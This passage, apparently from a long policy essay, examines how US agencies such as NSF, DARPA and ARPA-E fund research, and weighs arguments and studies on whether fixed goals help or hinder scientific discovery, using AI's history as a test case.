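NSF had already started one of the new kinds of organization that Kratsios recommends. In May 2026 NSF announced X-Labs, with $1.5 billion over ten years for independent teams working full time on a specific scientific or technical challenge. The scheme combines features of both traditional approaches:

| | DARPA program | Ordinary NSF grant | X-Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem | The program manager | The researcher | NSF chooses a topic, and the team chooses a "mission" within it |
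| Who proposes the targets | Usually the program manager | No binding targets | The team, in negotiation with NSF |
| What happens after a missed target | The manager may change it or end the contract | Usually nothing | NSF doesn't pay for it, but the team can ask to renegotiate |
| Who does the work | Universities, companies and laboratories | Mostly university groups | A team free of any parent institution's control |

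According to NSF's solicitation, a team first receives up to $1.5 million for a preparatory phase of nine to 12 months. NSF then decides which teams will receive up to $50 million a year for two to three years, and reviews them again before any further phase. The teams must be able to hire, spend and change their technical approach without a university's permission, and NSF wants them to make decisions "in days not weeks".

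The argument for X-Labs is that some useful projects suit neither universities nor companies. Kratsios's example is mapping the wiring of a mammal's brain. That would take a large team of engineers years, which is too much for a professor with a few graduate students. A company would have little reason to pay for it because the resulting map would benefit everyone.

The budget is small for this purpose. It averages $150 million a year, enough for three teams at the maximum rate or 15 at $10 million each. By November NSF had announced five topics, according to its page for the initiative: scientific instruments, quantum systems, AI for physical systems, working out what biological sequences do, and the physical limits of computation. NSF's rules exclude technologies that already attract substantial private investment, which could be awkward for the AI topic, since companies that apply AI to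 robots have raised billions of dollars.

NSF's staff had also left much undecided. R&D World's *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* describes a public session on June 30 at which officials could not say how much of the money teams could spend on laboratories or give details about who would own inventions. They had not written the criteria for advancing teams beyond the preparatory phase, although proposals on quantum systems were due on July 24. Some flexibility is reasonable in a new program, and DARPA's managers also change targets as they go. But team members have to decide whether to leave secure jobs before they know how NSF will judge their team. This may deter people at poorer institutions more than those with wealthy backers.

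### Open questions and experiments in funding

On August 17 NSF announced over $1.5 billion for foundational research, separate from the identical sum for X-Labs. It published 12 calls for proposals in basic and use-inspired research, offering awards of up to five years for ambitious questions and quick, short grants for testing new ideas. It is unclear how much of this funding is new. The University of Kentucky told its researchers that several of the calls update existing core programs to fit NSF's reorganization.

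NSF also plans to use the calls to run experiments on whether longer awards, faster decisions or different methods of review lead to better research. In October NSF said it was setting up an Office of Metascience (the study of how science works) to run such experiments and publish the results, though it had not yet hired anyone to lead it. Brian Stone, NSF's acting head, wrote in a letter to researchers that the office would assess new initiatives, expand those that work and end those that don't.

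Kratsios suggests, for example, that an agency could randomly decide which review panels get "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer rescue a proposal the others dislike. This would test the complaint that panels reject original work, as long as the office can require other parts of the agency to participate. Finding out whether golden tickets lead to fundamental discoveries would take longer. The first papers on reinforcement learning attracted little notice for years, so an office that measured citations after three years would probably have judged them failures.

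### The fight over NSF's budget

The harshest criticism concerns where the money comes from. Joel Widder, a longtime advocate for NSF, compares its 2024 and 2026 budgets in *IMHO* (Widder, 2026). Congress gave NSF's research account the same $7.18 billion in both years. The directorate that runs X-Labs grew from $618 million to $901 million, while the six older research directorates, including computing, lost $860 million between them. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level, but all six did.

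Widder also repeats *Science* magazine's reporting that NSF had cut hundreds of core programs by 20 to 30% or more, and that people inside the agency suspected the money was going to X-Labs, which Congress had not mentioned in its 2026 appropriation. NSF has not explained the cuts. X-Labs can't account for most of them, because the whole directorate that contains it gained only about a third of what the others lost. Much of the remaining money went to administration, polar research and programs that cut across the agency. Widder's stronger point is that the only directorate to gain was the one built around set missions, while those that mainly fund researchers' own questions all shrank.

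The White House and the two houses of Congress disagree widely on NSF's budget for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The budget for 2026 was $8.75 billion.

| Proposal for 2027 | Change from 2026 | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| White House request, April 2026 | Cut of 55% | $3.9 billion |
| House appropriators | Cut of 20% | $7 billion |
| Senate appropriators, November 2026 | Small increase | $8.8 billion |

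The size of the requested cut comes from Buntz's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough‘* (2026), the House position from McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026), and the Senate figure from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The White House request is hard to reconcile with the administration's priorities. In April it asked Congress to cut NSF, which exists largely to fund foundational research, by more than half, and in July it told agencies to shift their research toward foundational work. Under a budget of that size, NSF could keep its commitments to X-Labs only by taking an even larger share from grants for researchers' own questions.

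Congress has so far been more protective of NSF than the White House has. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) found the same pattern over the past 20 years. In early December 2026, Congress had not settled on a budget figure for the agency, which was running on temporary funding due to expire on December 11. The first X-Labs teams were due to start their preparatory phase that month, but NSF had not yet listed any awards.

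## Arguments over whether fixed goals help or hinder discovery

The fight over NSF's budget is partly about whether research goes better with a fixed goal, a question older than NSF. The best-known arguments come from an educator, a chemist, two AI researchers and a scholar of science policy. The history of AI can help test their claims about how discovery works.

### Flexner on useless knowledge

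Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study, recalls in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939) that he asked George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful scientific worker in the world. Eastman chose the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi. Flexner replied that Marconi was "inevitable" and that the real credit belonged to James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected them in 1887 and 1888. According to Flexner, neither of them cared whether the work was useful.

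Flexner's argument has four premises:

1. Most of the great discoveries that ended up benefiting people came from curiosity.
2. Their uses appeared later, often in another field. Carl Friedrich Gauss's work on non-Euclidean geometry, for example, later made relativity possible.
3. Thinking about uses would have kept the discoverers from succeeding.
4. The successes are worth far more than the money wasted on everything else.

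Flexner concluded that institutions should find able people and leave them alone.

The case against set problems depends on the third premise, which is the weakest. Flexner writes that the benefits of bacteriology could never have come about if Pasteur and others had been thinking of uses, but he soon praises Pasteur for drawing general conclusions from the practical problems of vines and beer. His other examples include probability theory, which mathematicians developed while studying gambling, and a better way of spinning rayon, which workers discovered when a French factory's water supply failed. The fourth premise also needs more support, since he compares the waste with the gains in one very successful science.

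However, Flexner did not think research needed useful results to justify it. He valued intellectual freedom for its own sake, as he did music and art, so no record of discoveries could refute his view.

### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

In *The Republic of Science*, Michael Polanyi (1962), a chemist who became a philosopher, tried to explain why scientists who choose their own problems don't get in each other's way. He compared them to helpers trying to finish an enormous jigsaw puzzle as quickly as possible. Dividing the pieces among them would fail, because few of any one person's pieces would fit together. The best method is to let everyone work on the puzzle in full view of the others, so that whenever somebody adds a piece, the rest can look for another that now fits.

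Polanyi thinks science works the same way. Nobody knows the final picture, so research can only advance step by step, and the person working on each part is best placed to choose the next step there. A director who made all the choices would reduce the whole group's effectiveness to that of one person.

Practical benefits are even harder to predict. In January 1945, Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC radio program what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and they couldn't think of any. Within months, the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy in accordance with Einstein's equation. The bomb is a good example of an unforeseen use, but it came from a large government program with a fixed goal.

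Polanyi also describes an attempt at planning in 1945, when a government committee asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. The lists were vague, and universities mostly ignored them. One recommended a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody told Polanyi, a professor of chemistry at Manchester. He took the episode as proof that a central authority can't do much better than scientists left to themselves. It proves much less, because the Royal Society was only giving advice, while a DARPA program manager has money and can end contracts.

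Polanyi's jigsaw argument is strong against a plan like Japan's Fifth Generation project, which chose logic programming for everyone at the start. It is weaker against a funder that sets only the problem and lets researchers choose their methods. Polanyi's approach also requires researchers to see one another's work. DARPA's speech teams met regularly to explain their systems, so they satisfied this condition better than companies that keep their training methods secret.

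Polanyi still wanted researchers to be subject to some authority. He thought grants should follow scientific opinion, which judges work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. He admitted that the demand for plausibility would sometimes suppress original work, but he thought science needed protection from cranks. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes his warnings about economic influence seriously but would moderate his main conclusions. Moderating them seems right, especially on peer review. Robert Cook-Deegan recalls in *Does NIH Need a DARPA?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) both frowned on funding neural networks when the physicist Leon Cooper was working on them, but a program manager at the Office of Naval Research funded him anyway. One official thus gave Cooper more freedom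 than other scientists would have.

### Stanley and Lehman's mazes

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, then at the University of Central Florida, argue from experiments with evolving programs that the steps toward a great result rarely resemble it. Someone who wanted computers to recognize photographs in 1990 would hardly have started by improving video games, but AlexNet ran on graphics cards made for gamers. A funder who pays for whatever looks closest to the goal may therefore reject the steps that lead there. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares the problem to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them together to get out.

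They tested the idea with simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that showed the direction of the exit. A program kept a population of 250 networks, selected those with the best scores, and altered and combined them to make new ones. Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of scoring a robot:

- **By the goal:** the closer it stopped to the exit, the higher its score.
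- **By novelty:** the farther it stopped from where other robots had stopped, the higher its score.
- **At random:** its score had nothing to do with what it did.

The novelty score is

n = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k,

where the d's are the squared distances to the k nearest places where other robots have stopped. The program compares each robot with the current population and with a stored list of earlier robots that did something new.

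A small maze shows the difference. Suppose the exit is 4 meters east of the start. A corridor leads straight toward it but ends at a wall after 3 meters. The only way around is to go 3 meters north, 4 meters east and 3 meters south. Two robots have already stopped, one at the start and one at the dead end, and k is 2.

| Where the next robot stops | Distance to the exit | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
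| Start | 4 | 4.5 |
| Dead end | 1 | 4.5 |
| First corner of the detour | 5 | 13.5 |
| Second corner of the detour | 3 | **17.5** |
| Exit | 0 | 8.5 |

Until a robot gets out, scoring by the goal favors the dead end over both corners of the detour, so the program keeps breeding robots that drive into the wall. The corners score better under novelty. Novelty scoring gives no special credit for reaching the exit, but the program checks whether each robot has reached it and stops when one has.

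Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on two mazes, with up to 250,000 trials per run. In the hard maze, a robot had to start by moving away from the exit. They also ran two of the methods 100 times on a version of the hard maze with two outer walls missing.

| Maze | Novelty | Goal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
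| Hard, with two outer walls missing | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

In the medium maze, both methods always succeeded, but scoring by the goal took about three times as many trials. In the hard maze, scoring by the goal did no better than chance. A simulated two-legged robot walked an average of 4.0 meters when the program rewarded novelty and 2.9 meters when it rewarded distance.

Other researchers have found much the same. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), goal-based scoring failed in all 100 runs of the most misleading maze. But *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) notes that the original mazes were designed to be deceptive. The experiments therefore show how badly a misleading score can fail, but they don't measure how often scores are misleading.

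### From mazes to funding agencies

Novelty search became much less effective when Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the maze. A robot could then score highly by wandering off in a slightly different direction outside the maze, without learning how to get through it. The problem was how easily a robot could do something new but useless, rather than the number of possibilities alone. Novelty search still found the exit reliably when they recorded each robot's position 200 times per trial instead of once. Research resembles the open maze, since a scientist can nearly always write a paper that differs a little from earlier ones. But scoring robots by how close they came to the exit worked no better in the open maze, so the result doesn't support fixed goals either.

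Cost is another difference between novelty search and research funding. Successful runs in the hard maze needed about 35,000 trials on average, and no agency can pay for 35,000 projects to get one success.

A program manager can also change the goal, as DARPA did when it dropped the land vehicle's milestones. The maze program, by contrast, used the same score throughout, no matter how many robots hit the wall. This difference answers much of the argument against fixed goals, but the manager has to recognize a dead end in time, and DARPA took about three years to recognize this one.

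In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious an objective is, the less a score based on it helps in choosing a direction. Their 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, accepts objectives that are "sufficiently modest", a phrase quoted in a review of the book, *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!* ARPA's 1971 speech target was modest in this sense because it covered a limited vocabulary and a narrow subject, and error rates could guide researchers toward it. A target of ordinary conversation would have been much less helpful at the time.

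Lehman and Stanley also suggest using novelty to find a rough solution and a fixed objective to improve it. DARPA's later neural network programs did something similar when they tested and developed methods that other funders had already paid for.

The experiments don't directly support NSF's usual way of working, because its panels want evidence that a project is feasible, whereas novelty search rewards anything sufficiently different. Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is simply "better". The review of their book goes further, treating their results as evidence that people trying to cure cancer or end poverty should look for something new and interesting rather than whatever seems to bring them closer to the goal. Experiments with a few mazes and a walking robot are too limited to support that conclusion.

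### Sarewitz's case for steering

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, thinks freedom is more often the problem than fixed goals are. In *Saving Science* (2016), he calls Vannevar Bush's belief in "the free play of free intellects" a "beautiful lie". He argues that science advances fastest when somebody steers it toward solving problems, and that it drifts when nobody does.

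Sarewitz supports the first claim mainly with examples from the Department of Defense. Early jet engines needed an overhaul about every hundred hours and used far more fuel than piston engines, but the military wanted fast aircraft and paid for decades of improvement. Army money and orders helped Bell Laboratories develop the transistor and understand the materials it was made from. Sarewitz traces 11 of the 13 technology areas essential to the iPhone to military investment. In his view, technology gives scientists new questions and tests their answers, because an aircraft designed from a bad theory won't fly.

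For the second claim, Sarewitz cites research that other scientists could not confirm. A biotechnology company reproduced only six of 53 landmark studies, and a project that repeated 100 psychology experiments confirmed 39% of the results. He blames a system that rewards scientists for publishing something new and striking. The robots outside Lehman and Stanley's open maze illustrate his complaint, since they were also rewarded for novelty that led nowhere.

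But much of his evidence comes from medicine, where researchers often have a practical goal. Scientists have tested many Alzheimer's drugs on mice. Of 244 compounds that reached clinical trials between 2002 and 2012, American regulators approved one, and it doesn't work very well. A drug that helps mice looks like progress toward a cure, so this is also a good example of researchers pursuing a worthwhile goal with a misleading score.

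His account of the military is similarly weak on AI. He writes that ARPA "essentially created computer science as an academic discipline" by funding MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and others. Time-sharing supports his case, because ARPA wanted interactive computing. But ARPA gave its AI laboratories few specific objectives, so their successes are better evidence for generous funding than for steering.

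Sarewitz's best example of outsiders improving the choice of research is a breast cancer program that Congress gave to the Army in 1992. Patients helped select the projects. One of the first, which NIH's reviewers had repeatedly turned down, was led by Dennis Slamon and contributed to the drug Herceptin. The patients chose the disease and Slamon had the idea, which is how problem-driven funding should work. But after the program had run for 20 years and spent $2 billion, Fran Visco, who had led the campaign for it, was asking what it had achieved.

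### The replies to Sarewitz

Several scientists and writers replied to Sarewitz in *Must Science Be Useful?*, a 2017 collection of letters in The New Atlantis. Stephen Curry, a biologist at Imperial College London, listed breakthroughs he thought Sarewitz had overlooked, including antibiotics, nuclear fission and plate tectonics. The physicist Michael Merrifield pointed out that the World Wide Web came from a particle physics laboratory. He also quoted J. J. Thomson, who discovered the electron, on the use of X-rays to find bullets in wounded soldiers. Thomson thought research aimed at finding bullets might have produced better probes, but never X-rays.

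Sarewitz answered that Alexander Fleming was studying resistance to infection when he discovered penicillin, and that the Web's inventors were trying to solve the practical problem of sharing information. Merrifield had also credited radio astronomers with technology used in Wi-Fi, so Sarewitz noted that radio astronomy itself grew out of Bell Laboratories' attempts to reduce noise on telephone calls. Either side could keep giving such examples indefinitely, because a long enough history usually includes both curiosity and a practical need. Examples can settle the argument only if people first agree which step deserves the credit.

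Jeff Tsao of Sandia National Laboratories and Venkatesh Narayanamurti of Harvard gave the most persuasive reply. They argued that the right relationship between science and technology depends on how far a field has developed. Curiosity drove quantum mechanics at first, but later the theory and inventions such as the transistor advanced together. This would explain why both sides have so many good examples, though it does little to help a funder decide what stage a field has reached.

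Sarewitz conceded more than his original essay suggests. He wants governments to protect some pure research from demands for relevance and treat it as an overhead cost, with politicians deciding how much to spend. So he and most of his critics disagree largely about what share of research to protect in this way.

American policy is also unsettled. Pirtle (2026), in *A better mythology for science?*, notes that the White House's July report cites Polanyi and rejects the linear model, but calls science the "pool of knowledge" underlying technology, much as Vannevar Bush did.

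### What the arguments predict about AI

Flexner, Polanyi and Sarewitz were not writing mainly about AI, and Stanley and Lehman did not base their case on its history. That history can therefore serve as a test, as long as the arguments are specific enough to be wrong:

| Argument | What AI's history should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Flexner | The main ideas came from people who had no use in mind | Important ideas that came from work on practical problems |
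| Polanyi | Progress was fastest where researchers chose their own next steps and could see each other's results | A central plan that picked the right method early and beat everyone else |
| Stanley and Lehman | Important steps looked unpromising by the measures of the time, and distant goals misled people more than near ones | Breakthroughs that came from steadily improving a score |
| Sarewitz | Work toward a machine somebody needed produced deeper and more reliable results than open-ended work | Fundamental ideas from researchers with no customer or set problem |

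A single case can support one argument for freedom and count against another. Yann LeCun's network for reading ZIP codes fits poorly with Flexner's argument, because AT&T had an obvious use for it. It is consistent with Polanyi's, since LeCun was already pursuing the method before he joined the company. The transformer fits poorly with Stanley and Lehman's argument, because it beat earlier systems on a standard translation test as soon as it appeared, and a funder who looked only at scores would have backed it. Backpropagation fits their argument much better. In 1986 researchers were showing that it could learn family trees, a result that would not have impressed a funder who wanted a machine to translate Russian.

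## Studies that compare funding methods

People on both sides of this argument can always find another example, so some researchers have tried counting cases instead. In the 1960s, the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation (NSF) each traced recent inventions back to the research behind them. The Department of Defense concluded that research was most useful when somebody had a practical problem to solve, while NSF found that research with no practical purpose had come first in every case.

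### Hindsight and TRACES

*Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), a study by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, examined 20 pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, sea mines and a transport aircraft. Teams of government scientists and engineers spent about three months on each, looking for science and technology that earlier equipment of the same kind had not used. They traced each item back to the people who had the idea and first tested it. They documented 710 of these episodes, which they called events.

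Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran Project Hindsight, reported in *Science* in 1967 that only 0.3% of the scientific and technological events that contributed to the weapons they studied were undirected research. In 61% of the events, the researchers were trying to meet the needs of a particular system. In more than 85% of the technological events, people working on an application had defined the problem first. Basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more.

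The National Science Foundation, which depended on Congress's faith in undirected research, commissioned its own study from the IIT Research Institute in Chicago. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a way of trapping molecules in frozen gas to study them). About 70% of the events behind these innovations were "nonmission" research, in which scientists sought understanding without much regard for its use.

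The two studies looked at very different lengths of history. Hindsight's teams counted only research done since 1945, so they went back about 20 years. NSF's researchers went back as far as the 1850s. They began the history of ferrites with crystal chemistry in 1895, more than 50 years before computer makers first used the materials. They also worked out how much of each kind of research scientists had finished by a given time before the innovation:

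| Years before the innovation | Nonmission research already finished | Mission-oriented research already finished |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

By a rough calculation from these figures, the cutoff explains a good deal of the disagreement but can't bring the nonmission share anywhere near 0.3%. Out of 100 events, 70 would be nonmission research, and a 20-year limit would exclude 49 of those. Even if it excluded none of the other 30, the nonmission share would fall only to 41%. With a ten-year limit, it would fall to 26%.

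The two studies' results also differ partly because they chose different kinds of inventions. NSF chose new ones, while Hindsight's teams mostly studied improved versions of existing weapons and ignored whatever the earlier versions had already used. For example, comparing the Minuteman II missile with the Minuteman I leaves out nearly all the physics that made the Minuteman I possible.

The two studies also classified research differently. Hindsight counted work as directed if it belonged to a larger program coordinated by an agency such as the Navy. The NSF study counted work as nonmission unless it was meant for a specific application. A Navy-funded study of how metals crack could therefore count as directed in one and nonmission in the other. Neither study had a separate category for what Stokes called use-inspired basic research.

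Despite the percentages, the final Hindsight report cautioned that the project had not examined the role of basic science. It noted that people who did not know wave mechanics would have been unlikely to invent the transistor. Undirected research had contributed to weapons mainly through what engineers learned at university.

The teams also looked at important scientific contributions by people who were not recognized experts at the time. Typically, such a person had disagreed with colleagues about which approach would work, moved elsewhere and found new funding. Leon Cooper's neural network research, which the Navy supported when civilian agencies were unenthusiastic, fits this pattern. The report recommended keeping several sources of funding for every field.

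A similar study of AI would depend just as much on the cutoff. A 20-year period ending with AlexNet's victory in 2012 would include ImageNet and the graphics cards, but not backpropagation, the first convolutional networks or Rosenblatt's perceptron. Going back further would strengthen the case for letting researchers choose their questions. It would add little to the case for funding through civilian agencies, since the Navy helped pay for both the perceptron and backpropagation.

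### Patents and startups at MIT

Piore and colleagues supplemented their MIT interviews with data on all the research projects there that received outside money between 1997 and 2008. They linked the awards to patents, licenses and new companies. Their preliminary figures, with the average award worked out from them, are:

| | DARPA | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Awards | 519 | 2,988 |
| Total funding | $1,090 million | $1,671 million |
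| Average award | $2.1 million | $0.56 million |
| Awards that led to a patent | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| Patents | 153 | 258 |
| Funding per patent | $7.12 million | $6.48 million |
| Startups | 20 | 20 |
| Funding per startup | $54.5 million | $83.6 million |

A DARPA award was four times as likely as an NSF award to lead to a patent, but it was also almost four times as large, which alone could account for most of the gap. NSF could make 3.75 of its own awards for the price of one DARPA award. If each had an independent 3% chance of leading to a patent, the chance that at least one would do so is about 11%.

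Piore and colleagues write that DARPA did better than every other agency on all their measures, but by their own figures, NSF and the Navy spent less per patent. The Navy's figure, $6.05 million, may be wrong, because the Navy's and the Army's totals in the patent table are swapped in the startup table.

DARPA appears to have done better than NSF on startups, but the numbers are small. If the 40 startups had been divided in proportion to funding, DARPA would have had about 16 and NSF about 24. DARPA had four more than that, which could easily be due to chance.

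Neither patents nor startups come close to measuring fundamental discovery. Funding per patent depends heavily on the subject. The Department of Energy spent $80 million per patent at MIT, probably because it funded a lot of nuclear and fusion physics, and that figure doesn't show that the physics was bad. American law also generally doesn't allow patents on mathematical methods as such, including backpropagation and temporal difference learning. Startups are no better as a measure, because the companies that profit from a general method may have no connection with the researchers who discovered it, and a method can take decades to become commercially important, as reinforcement learning did.

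Citations would be more informative. Piore and colleagues collected them but did not include them in these preliminary results.

### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grants

Biomedicine offers a better comparison, because two funders there have supported similar scientists on different terms. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, funds people rather than projects. It supports them for five years, usually renews the appointment at least once, and encourages them to take risks. If it drops someone, it keeps paying for two more years while the scientist looks for other funding. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds a specific project for three to five years, and reviewers weigh preliminary results heavily.

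*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mostly on NIH funding. The institute picks scientists who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would have overstated the effect of its support. The researchers therefore used each scientist's earlier record to estimate the chance of an appointment, gave more weight to prize winners with a higher chance, and compared how the two groups' output changed after the appointments.

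The institute's scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group would suggest, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that attracted fewer citations, adjusted for the papers' age, than even their least-cited earlier work. Since their total output rose by about the same proportion, flops made up roughly the same share of their papers as before, while the share in the top 1% rose. They also moved into new subjects more often, judging by the keywords on their papers.

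*Funding Breakthrough Research at the National Institutes of Health* (Azoulay, 2015) explains several weaknesses in the study, which Azoulay co-wrote. It is a teaching case for business students, with a fictional NIH official. The scientists were not assigned to their funding at random. The researchers also lacked complete budgets for the laboratories, so they could not tell whether the institute's scientists did better because of its patience or because they had more money. The institute appointed only about 20 exceptional people a year, and its method may not work for the roughly 2,000 good scientists who received NIH's main grant for the first time each year.

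The study also can't show whether funders should set problems, because scientists with either kind of funding proposed their own questions. Its comparison of patient and less patient funding is still relevant to AI, since DARPA's directors have differed a great deal in how soon they demanded results.

Even NIH's grants gave researchers more freedom in practice than their terms suggested. In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and advised Capecchi to drop the third, which was to change chosen genes in mammal cells. Capecchi spent nearly all the money on it anyway. It worked, and in 1984 the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. A count of discoveries by funder would credit this one to NIH's ordinary grants, although NIH's reviewers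 had advised against the project.

### Why tolerating failure might help

Gustavo Manso, who worked on the Howard Hughes study, also developed a theory of how patience affects what people try. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) models a person who works for two periods and can succeed or fail in each. A familiar method succeeds with probability p. A new method starts with a lower estimated probability, q, but if it succeeds once, the estimate rises to r, which is higher than p. If it fails, the person can go back to the familiar method.

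Repeating the familiar method gives 2p successes on average. Trying the new one gives q + qr + (1 − q)p, so it is worth trying if

q ≥ p / (1 + r − p).

Suppose the familiar method succeeds 60% of the time. The new one has a 45% chance of being right, in which case it always works, and otherwise it never works. Here r is 1, so the new method is worth trying if q is at least 0.43. Now suppose a funder stops paying after the first failure:

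| | Average successes with the new method | Average successes with the familiar method |
|---|---|---|
| Funding lasts both periods | **1.23** | 1.20 |
| Funding ends after a failure | 0.90 | **0.96** |

A sensible researcher would choose the new method under the first rule and the safer one under the second, even though the research itself is the same.

Manso then asks how to pay someone whose choice of method the funder can't observe. A bonus for early success encourages people to use the familiar method, which is more likely to succeed at first. The best contract for exploration therefore tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. Someone who fails and then succeeds should earn more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

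The theory still leaves room for ending projects, because the threat of losing funding discourages people from doing no work. Manso finds that the best policy for encouraging exploration may be to end projects more readily or less readily than the results alone would justify, depending on whether the greater danger is that people do no work or that they stick to known methods. Frequent feedback also helps, because people need to know when an idea has failed. This supports DARPA's regular meetings, as long as a team doesn't immediately lose its contract over a bad report.

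In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory. Volunteers ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds and could follow a previous manager's advice or try other locations and recipes. Some received a fixed wage, some a share of the profits from every round, and some a share of the profits from the last ten rounds only. The third group explored more and ended up with better businesses. But the volunteers could see their profits after every round, whereas a scientist may work for years without knowing whether an idea has failed or needs a faster computer.

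Some DARPA managers have set similar terms on their own. Larry Jackel, for example, gave his robot teams an easy target for the first 18 months. Tony Tether's go/no-go reviews are closer to the second row of the table. Jackel ran the program while Tether was director, so a manager could soften the agency's usual terms.

### When managers overrule reviewers

The best evidence on managers' judgment comes from ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's version of DARPA. According to Azoulay and colleagues' paper on the ARPA model, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney's work on ARPA-E was, as of 2018, the only quantitative study to use an ARPA agency's internal data.

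Goldstein and Kearney looked at which proposals managers chose when they departed from the reviewers' ranking. Managers tended to favor proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. An average score hides this enthusiasm. Suppose two reviewers give a proposal 5 out of 5 and two give it 1, while all four give another proposal 3.5. A panel that goes by averages will fund the second, but an agency looking for rare successes may do better with the first.

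Projects that managers funded despite lower review scores showed no clear sign of doing worse than the others on early measures such as papers and patents. This is mildly encouraging for people who favor DARPA's methods. It may mean that the managers chose well, or that review scores are poor predictors of which of several good proposals will succeed. Nobody knows what the proposals that managers rejected would have produced.

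Review scores are informative in some settings. Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that better-scored projects produced more papers, citations and patents, even after accounting for the scientists' earlier records. They too could study only funded projects. Reviewers may be good at ranking proposals that resemble earlier successes but poor at recognizing something like Capecchi's third project.

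Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti, one of the scientists who replied to Sarewitz, also compared nearly 4,000 awards that the Department of Energy made between 2009 and 2015. Some came from ARPA-E and the rest from offices that specialized in basic science or in applied technology. The odds that an award would lead to both a paper and a patent were at least five times higher at ARPA-E than for similar awards elsewhere in the department, and ARPA-E's awards did not produce fewer papers. This supports Stokes's view that one project can seek both understanding and practical use, and it weakens the claim that set problems crowd out science. But most projects that produce both a paper and a patent will not change a field.

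### Letting applicants choose the problem

*Opening Up Military Innovation* (2021), by Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong, comes closest to isolating the effect of who chooses the problem. It studies an Air Force program for small companies. The Air Force traditionally told companies in some detail what it wanted. In 2018 it also began holding open competitions, in which companies proposed their own ideas for something the Air Force might use. Both kinds of competition ran at the same time, so they could be compared.

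One study compared companies that had narrowly won an award with companies that had narrowly lost. Companies with almost the same score are probably similar, so later differences between them are likely to come from the award. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to attract private investment and to sell technology to the military. Winning a conventional competition had neither effect, but made the company more likely to win further awards from the same program.

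This is stronger causal evidence than any of the other studies of real funders offer, and it favors letting applicants choose their own topics. But it concerns small companies developing products, and the Air Force's conventional topics could be much narrower than a DARPA problem. A company that has to supply a particular component has little room to propose something unexpected, so the result may reflect overly detailed specifications more than problem-driven funding in general. The open competitions also attracted younger companies with less experience of military work, though the researchers found some evidence that this did not fully explain the result.

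### Why the evidence is so thin

DARPA withheld its project data from Piore and colleagues, arguing that its real purpose was to help the armed forces and that patents and citations don't measure such help. The objection is fair, but it is a poor reason to withhold a list of projects, because outsiders could use the list to look for better measures.

Without such a list, historians tend to study the projects people remember. The most extensive history of DARPA's work that Piore and colleagues knew of, a three-volume study from around 1990, covered most of its famous successes. The researchers chose projects largely because records were available. They left out projects that DARPA abandoned, or considered but never started, so nobody can use the study to work out how often DARPA succeeded.

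Credit for a discovery is hard to divide among funders even when the records are good. The paper that introduced attention lists several Canadian funders and two computing services. Giving each full credit counts the discovery several times, while dividing the credit equally assumes computer time mattered as much as a professor's salary.

The most serious difficulty is that important discoveries are rare. Azoulay and colleagues point out that nobody can accurately measure how often one-in-a-thousand ideas occur in the time politicians have to decide on a program. If one award in a thousand led to a fundamental discovery, there would be a 59% chance that DARPA's 519 awards at MIT included none. If the rate were twice as high, the chance would still be 35%. Twelve years of awards at one of the world's leading universities therefore could not show which rate was correct.

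Agencies also have to consider the research that their choices displace, though nobody can observe what it would have produced.

### A trial that would do better

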